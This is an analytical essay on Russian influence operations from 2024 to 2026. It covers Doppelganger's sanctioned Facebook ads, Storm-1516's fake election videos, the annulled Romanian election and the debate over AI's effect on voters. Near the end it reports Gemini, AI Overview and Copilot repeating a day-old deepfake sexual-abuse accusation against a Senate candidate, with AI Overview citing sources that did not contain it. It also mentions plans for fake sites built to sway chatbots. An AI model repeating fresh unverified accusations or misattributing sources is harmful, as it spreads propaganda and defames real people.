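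On the same day, the Treasury froze the assets of ten people and two Russian organisations, and the State Department offered a $10 million reward for information, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Prosecutors also charged two RT employees over almost $10 million that went to a Tennessee company and paid for videos by American influencers, who said they had not known about the scheme. Two weeks later, Meta banned RT from its apps worldwide, Fortune (2024) reported.

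### The Facebook ads

Meta could ban RT easily because RT used its own name, but the Social Design Agency never used its own. On 17 January 2025 The New York Times reported that the agency had placed more than 8,000 political ads on Facebook, despite sanctions that barred companies from doing business with it. Slashdot's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns Eluded Meta's Efforts To Block Them* excerpts the article without naming the reporter. According to those excerpts, the ads ran over 15 months ending in October 2024, earned Meta an estimated $338,000 and drew more than 123,000 clicks. The figures came from a study by Bouchaud and colleagues for Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics, which track disinformation, and covered only France, Germany, Poland and Italy.

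That works out at about $42 and 15 clicks an ad, or $2.75 a click. The spending and clicks are estimates, because Meta's public ad library shows how many accounts a political ad reached in the EU, but not its exact cost or how many people clicked. The researchers took their rates from 480 screenshots of the agency's own advertising accounts, taken in the summer of 2022. On average, the agency paid $3.22 per thousand accounts reached, and 0.57 per cent of the people reached clicked.

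At those rates a click costs about 57 cents. The $2.75 figure is probably so much higher because the cost covers all the ads, while the researchers estimated clicks only for ads with links. The study's two sets of totals also differ. Its summary, which The Times used, gives 123,000 clicks and $338,000, while the main text gives 192,000 clicks and $330,616, or about 24 clicks an ad and $1.72 a click. The margins of error in the main text are only a per cent or two, but they don't account for possible changes in prices or readers' habits since 2022.

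On either count, very few people followed the ads to a propaganda site. But people could understand a cartoon without clicking on it, so clicks don't show how far the ads reached. The cost estimate implies that the ads reached accounts about 100 million times, counting the same person again for each new ad. One set, which falsely accused Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists, appeared two days after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and reached more than 237,000 accounts. It is not known whether that set changed anyone's view of Ukraine.

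The ads are more useful as evidence about enforcement. The EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023 and the United States did so on 20 March 2024, though The Times gave the American date as April. Neither step seems to have slowed the spending. By the study's estimates, spending averaged about $26,000 a month in late 2023, $29,000 in early 2024 and $32,000 from April to July. Around $138,000 of it came after the American sanctions.

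| Period | Estimated spending | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | $78,373 | $26,000 |
| January to March 2024 | $87,173 | $29,000 |
| April to July 2024 | $129,689 | $32,000 |

Part of the explanation is that a sanctions list contains a company's name, and apparently nobody checked the names advertisers gave Meta. Some entered a full stop as the beneficiary, and one entered "Fake". Meta may not have known who was paying for any given ad, but it had been publishing reports on the operation since 2022, and outside researchers with much less data recognised the ads. The researchers could tie only 360 ads directly to the agency's cartoons and identified most of the rest as Doppelganger by other means, so The Times's statement that the agency itself posted all 8,000 is likely but not proven.

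Meta's blocking had some effect. In minutes from June 2024, agency staff complained that political advertising in Germany was "100% disabled", although they still saw "loopholes" in France, Poland and Italy. They discussed switching to pictures without links and noted that cat videos were doing well. The study's estimates for the period after the EU sanctions reach its full total by the end of July, so by August the ads had either stopped or become good enough to avoid detection by the researchers.

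Meta told the news agency AFP that it had been "the first tech company to uncover the campaign" and had blocked tens of thousands of related posts, the Kyiv Post reported. Both claims may be true, but they don't explain why the company was still accepting the money. Alexandre Alaphilippe, who runs EU DisinfoLab, held European regulators responsible as well, telling The Times that platforms must apply Europe's laws, according to Raw Story's *Meta’s ‘critical shortcomings’ led to Russian disinformation campaign on platform*.

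### Whether exposure helps the operators

Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (Foreign Affairs, September 2024) that Western publicity helped the Social Design Agency sell its work to the Kremlin. The agency depends on government money, and officials in Moscow can't easily check whether its cartoons have changed minds in Germany, so an alarmed report from a Western government or newspaper looks like independent proof that they have.

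The leaked files support his account of how the agency behaved. From September 2023 its monitoring team collected foreign coverage of Doppelganger for a report on the agency's activities. In another document, staff counted how many posts by fact-checkers in four European countries concerned the agency's own material. They treated these fact-checks as evidence that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany, and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain.

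Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, found something similar in hacked correspondence. The agency kept a folder of publications about Doppelganger's work, intended for the Presidential Administration. It included American politicians' reposts of the story about Zelensky's yachts, along with efforts to debunk it. Lyndell credits the story to Doppelganger, but it had also run on Dougan's D.C. Weekly, so the agency may have been taking credit for work it shared with another operation or had little to do with. She judges that the team had "more failures than successes".

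American officials argued the opposite. In the months before the government closed several of its teams working on foreign influence in 2025, they told The Times that exposing propaganda operations could disrupt them and blunt their impact. The Meliorator advisory was meant to help other platforms find the same software, and a NATO official said the joint response would show Putin "that we know what's happening". There are signs that exposure also hurt the agency. In a chat from December 2024, three months after the Justice Department published material from Gambashidze's meeting notes, someone listed questions for "Ilya", the agency's founder, including why he had kept records of closed meetings. The question points to a security problem at the agency, and probably a morale problem as well.

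The agency kept operating after it was exposed. Baker and Bengani describe files dated as late as April 2026, with plans for fake reference sites meant to influence search engines and AI chatbots. That October, Alethea found Doppelganger back on X before the US midterms, with more than 1,000 accounts producing an estimated 150,000 reposts in three days. X's suspensions had removed about three-quarters of those by 10 October, and the original posts drew little genuine engagement.

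This counts against deterrence, but it doesn't prove Rid right, because the Kremlin might have kept paying without any Western coverage. The files show that the agency used the coverage as advertising, but they are much weaker evidence that it persuaded the people who set the agency's budget.

The two positions are also less opposed than they look, because there are different kinds of exposure. Publishing a list of domains and accounts lets platforms block them and forces the operators to rebuild. Calling Doppelganger "a sophisticated influence operation", as The Times did in January 2025, citing American and European officials, mostly gives the agency a quotation for its next report to the Kremlin. An estimate of 15 clicks an ad would be much less useful to it.

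## The 2024 election, Romania and the dispute over AI's effect, 2024 to 2026

The Social Design Agency bought ads under names like "Clever Finance Kingdom", but other Russian propagandists went on camera as themselves in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign. Mira Terada, who runs the Foundation to Battle Injustice in Moscow, interviewed a supposed whistle-blower about election fraud in Arizona. John Mark Dougan, on a podcast on the video site Rumble, interviewed someone who posed as a former student of Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and accused Walz of sexual assault. Both interviews were fake, according to The New York Times' *How Russia Openly Escalated Its Election Interference Efforts* (2024). Dougan texted a Times reporter that things were "looking good" as the results came in.

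The Times wrote that the Kremlin's operatives "no longer bothered to hide" their role, which describes Terada and Dougan on camera but not the whole campaign. Dougan still denied owning the fake news sites. The operators also hid their part in one of the most popular videos, in which a man who said he was from Haiti claimed he would vote many times for Kamala Harris in Georgia. The video first appeared on the X account of an American in Massachusetts. Tuquero (2024) reports in *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* that the American told CNN a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post it and had paid him about ten times before.

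Another fake video showed someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. It and the Georgia video each got hundreds of thousands of views, mainly on X, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*. American agencies publicly disputed each video within about a day, but new fakes kept appearing, and more than one official compared the work to the arcade game Whac-a-Mole.

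The Times wrote that any impact on the race "remains uncertain". Darren Linvill of Clemson University told Tuquero that Russian influence had played "only a marginal role" and was one of a thousand factors in Trump's victory. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue thought it was impossible to tell whether such campaigns change how people vote. Linvill is probably right, but he hadn't measured the effect either, so Smith's answer is safer.

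### What AI did for Storm-1516

The Bucks County and Georgia videos came from Storm-1516. Linvill and Patrick Warren, who had first identified the operation, traced at least 52 false stories to it between August 2023 and early October 2024. Its best-known videos did not need generative AI, because people who appeared to be actors played the roles. These included the voter in Georgia, the person ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania, a former student of Walz's and "Alicia Brown", who claimed that Harris had hit her with a car in 2011. Linvill's team found evidence that the operation had hired West African actors before.

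It isn't always clear whether a video used an actor or AI. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists a video of a supposed former student of Walz's as a "purported deepfake". This may not be the video with an actor, since there were at least three similar accusations against Walz.

AI mattered more for the websites that carried the stories than for the videos. Language models filled Dougan's sites with articles, so the stories could appear there as news. The Harris story ran on the website of "KBSF San Francisco News", a station that doesn't exist. Linvill compared the method to a 1983 KGB campaign that planted a letter in an Indian newspaper to blame the United States for AIDS. He said a handful of people can now do the same in a couple of days, thanks to "everything from email and automatic payments systems to AI". He listed AI last, and one part of the method,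 paying a stranger in Massachusetts $100, doesn't require it.

### What governments could do about Dougan

The American government had sanctioned the Russian companies behind Doppelganger, but officials told The Times that they could not act against Dougan's efforts because he was an American citizen. They did not say which law prevented them. Florida still wanted him on the older charges, but he was in Moscow.

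In the week before the election, many of the sites Dougan had registered with NameCheap, an American domain provider, went offline. Officials said the company had made the decision itself, and its chief executive didn't answer questions. "Not my sites," Dougan wrote to The Times, adding that whoever owned them had "accomplished what they wanted to do". He had a point about the timing, since a story that has already spread on X can keep circulating without the site where it started. The network kept adding sites the following year.

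The European Union could go further than Washington, and on 15 December 2025 it put Dougan on a sanctions list. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) lists him as an American and Russian national and accuses him of operating CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516. People on the list face an asset freeze and a travel ban, and EU citizens and companies may not give them money or other resources, according to *Russian hybrid threats*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Council based the link to Russian military intelligence on reports by Western authorities and independent investigators, and presented no evidence of its own. The hacked files from Dougan's devices later supported those reports.

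The sanctions probably had little effect on him, because he lives in Moscow and his backers paid him there. They may hinder the network more if European hosting companies check who their customers are, but Meta had an advertiser under the name "Fake", which suggests that some companies don't check.

### A "decisive role" in Romania

Seven months after the American election, Myers, writing with Thompson, made a much larger claim about AI in *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy*, citing officials and experts who believed that the technology had begun to affect election results "for the first time".

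They took their numbers from the International Panel on the Information Environment, an organisation of scientists based in Switzerland. The panel found that people had used AI in more than 80 per cent of 2024 elections, and documented 215 instances. According to the Oman Observer's reprint, *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025), AI had a harmful role in 69 per cent of the cases. In a quarter of the cases, candidates used AI for themselves, for example to translate speeches into local dialects.

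The panel compiled its list from government statements, research and news reports. This is a sensible way to find where AI was used, but deepfakes are more likely to make the news than translated speeches, so the harmful share is probably too high. None of these figures measures AI's effect on voters, and an election counts towards the 80 per cent whether voters saw one fake picture or thousands.

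The case for an effect therefore rests on Romania. Myers and Thompson wrote that, according to government officials, a Russian influence operation using AI had "tainted" the first round of the presidential election there, and a court had nullified the result. They added, without attribution, that this was the first major election in which AI had played "a decisive role in the outcome". This is true only if AI either put the leading candidate in first place or caused the court to annul the round.

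The candidate was Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist who ran without a party and had polled in single digits. On 24 November 2024 he came first with 22.94 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence files about the campaign, and on 6 December the court unanimously annulled the entire election, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025).

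The files alleged interference by a foreign "state actor", according to Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* describes their contents as cyberattacks and a "Russian-style TikTok campaign". Resemblance to Russian methods is weak evidence that Russia was behind the campaign. The known cyberattack was also limited. Romania's domestic intelligence service said the attackers had broken into only a mapping server linked to the electoral registry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*.

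TikTok later reported removing a network of 27,217 fake accounts that promoted Georgescu and a nationalist party, AUR. The accounts had 70,800 followers between them, an average of fewer than three each. VSquare reported that the operators worked through a company that sells fake interactions, but this does not show who paid for the operation.

Some of the money came from Romania's centre-right National Liberal Party, which had hired an agency, Kensington Communication, to have about 130 influencers describe the qualities of a good president on TikTok without naming a candidate. The videos ended up helping Georgescu, according to an investigation by the Romanian outlet Snoop, summarised in *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024). Someone had changed the campaign's hashtag from "balance and seriousness" to "balance and uprightness" on FameUp, the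 platform that connected the agency with the influencers. Georgescu's supporters then used the new hashtag, and the campaign's message reached 2.4 million views, according to IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*.

Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu* reported that Kensington said it had not promoted Georgescu or changed the hashtag. Snoop relied on a confidential source for the tax authorities' findings, so they should also be treated with some caution. But Romania's intelligence services had listed the same hashtag among the signs of a campaign for Georgescu. At least one part of what looked like foreign interference seems to have begun as an ordinary Romanian party campaign.

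Other money came from a Romanian TikTok user, Bogdan Peșchir, who gave more than €1 million on the platform, according to IntelliNews' *Romanian authorities reveal over €50mn funding for pro-Russian presidential candidate Georgescu*. Mădălina Botan, the Bucharest professor whom Myers and Thompson quoted on AI, covered the payments in slides published by EDMO (2025), a European network of disinformation researchers. She listed $381,000 paid through FameUp, named Peșchir and an agency of South African origin as funders, and included the Liberals' part. None of this rules out Russian involvement. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) showed that Georgescu's supporters coordinated through Telegram. Foreign operators could have joined in or paid through others, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they did.

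The evidence about AI is even thinner. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process*, summarises the court's ruling as finding that "non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence" had distorted the equality of the candidates. But neither Dobrescu nor the European court, which also summarised the ruling, gives an example of a text, picture or video made with AI, and neither mentions Russia. The European court's account attributes the manipulative use of AI to "one candidate", meaning Georgescu. The Romanian judges may partly have been thinking of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is AI in a broad sense but has little to do with the fake photos and videos that Myers and Thompson were writing about. Botan's quotation in their article fits that reading, since she was talking about how quickly a piece of content had gone viral.

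The judges found that misinformation had distorted voters' choices, but their reasons concerned breaches of campaign rules. Georgescu's material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on electoral advertising, and he had declared a campaign budget of zero. A court can annul an election on those grounds without working out how many people would otherwise have voted differently. The widely reported ranking of his TikTok campaign as the ninth strongest in the world covers 13 to 26 November, which includes the two days after the vote, when many people were looking him up. People searched Google for his name nearly two million times on election night alone.

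Georgescu challenged the annulment at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and lost. The court rejected his main complaint because the right he invoked covers elections to a legislature, not to Romania's presidency. It didn't examine the evidence, so the ruling doesn't support Myers and Thompson's reporting.

The court named AI as one of its grounds for the annulment, but it is hard to believe that the judges would have let the result stand if AI had not been used, since the unlabelled videos and undeclared money would still have been there. Myers and Thompson could fairly report that officials blamed a Russian operation using AI, but "decisive" went well beyond the evidence, even if it meant only that AI led to the annulment.

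### Simon and Altay's case against alarm

A month later, Simon and Altay (2025) argued in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people had greatly overestimated AI's influence on elections. For a false story to change a vote, someone has to make it, a voter has to notice it, and it has to persuade that voter. Generative AI makes the first step easier, but Simon and Altay think the other two were always the hard ones.

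Their best evidence is research suggesting that political campaigns change few minds, even with professional staff, real candidates and, in the 2024 American election cycle, more than $15 billion in spending. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. Their own nine new experiments gave the same average. Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. If that many ads have little effect, a few fake news stories are unlikely to have more.

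They also argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People who want false stories about a politician can already find plenty, and a photo with a false caption serves them as well as a deepfake. Storm-1516's actors are a good example, as is D.C. Weekly, which published far more after adopting AI but was no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages from GPT-4 were persuasive, but that tailoring them to each reader, which only AI could do for so many voters, made no significant difference. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions considerably, as several experiments have shown. But the researchers in those experiments paid participants to talk to the chatbot, which a propagandist can't easily do.

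This argument is strong for the American presidential race but weaker for Romania. Kalla and Broockman's estimate comes from American general elections, where most voters have a party before the campaign starts. Georgescu had no party and many voters hardly knew him, so a few weeks of intense exposure could have moved far more people. Simon and Altay allow that AI content might have more impact where little other information is available. But in Romania this mostly points to the power of TikTok and paid influencers, and it doesn't show that AI was decisive.

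A better reply is that AI also affects whether people notice a story, because they increasingly ask chatbots what is true. Simon and Altay put the share of people who used AI to get news in 2025 at only 7 per cent, but expected it to grow. They compared a chatbot's errors to those of friends and relatives, which most people cope with. The comparison understates the problem, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks it that morning.

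### The 2026 midterms

The American officials who disputed the false videos in 2024 had much less support two years later. The FBI closed its task force on foreign influence early in Trump's second term, and the State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut more than 500 people, about 30 per cent of its staff, and scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center. CISA, the agency that helps protect election systems, lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who had monitored foreign disinformation.

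On 15 October 2026 intelligence officials tried to brief election staff on foreign threats for the first time in more than two years, but couldn't get the secure connection to work. The New York Times reported this the next day, according to InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of its article. Officials told The Times they did not know of the Doppelganger campaign Alethea had just found, though they had noticed that the operation was more active. The day before the failed briefing, X had announced it had blocked 13,000 accounts tied to Russian, Iranian and Chinese operations. So companies were still catching these campaigns, and it is hard to say what the government would have added with its old staff.

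In September The Times reported that, according to classified assessments, the Kremlin had authorised a new campaign to divide Americans (summarised in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms*, 2026). An operation called Matryoshka was spreading apparently AI-generated videos about Democratic Senate candidates, and some of the videos were made to look like reports by CNN, the BBC or The Times. Officials thought the Russian effort was smaller and less coordinated than some earlier ones. In October Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told reporters "it's a carnival out there", according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Matishak's *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that he and Senator Mark Warner also stressed that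 no country was trying to tamper with votes.

Storm-1516 had spent much of the time since 2024 targeting Europe. NewsGuard counted 30 false claims aimed at France and Germany as they took over more of the cost of Ukraine's defence. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual abuse. The story was almost the same as the one about Walz, but the accuser was probably a deepfake. The real former student, Zyon Lewis, said he was not the man in the video, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516.

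The video drew more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard's staff asked about it. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the Foreign Malign Influence Center, described the test in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* and concluded that AI had become a way to distribute propaganda as well as make it. She thought Storm-1516 might have benefited by accident, since nobody had shown that it was targeting chatbots.

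Chatbots don't always fail in this way. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published that August, reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All of them corrected the false premise. But the shelling happened in June, so fact-checkers had had time to publish. The Talarico video was less than a day old, and Brandt argues that chatbots are most likely to go wrong that early because they can find little reliable material.

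Her example is the best reply to Simon and Altay so far, but it is weaker evidence than she suggests for her claim that the chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse, and a voter who types that question has probably heard the story already. The chatbots may therefore have done more to confirm the accusation for people who had doubts about it than to spread it to new people. That could do real damage just before an election if many people asked, but only Google and Microsoft know how many did, and neither replied to NewsGuard's requests for comment.
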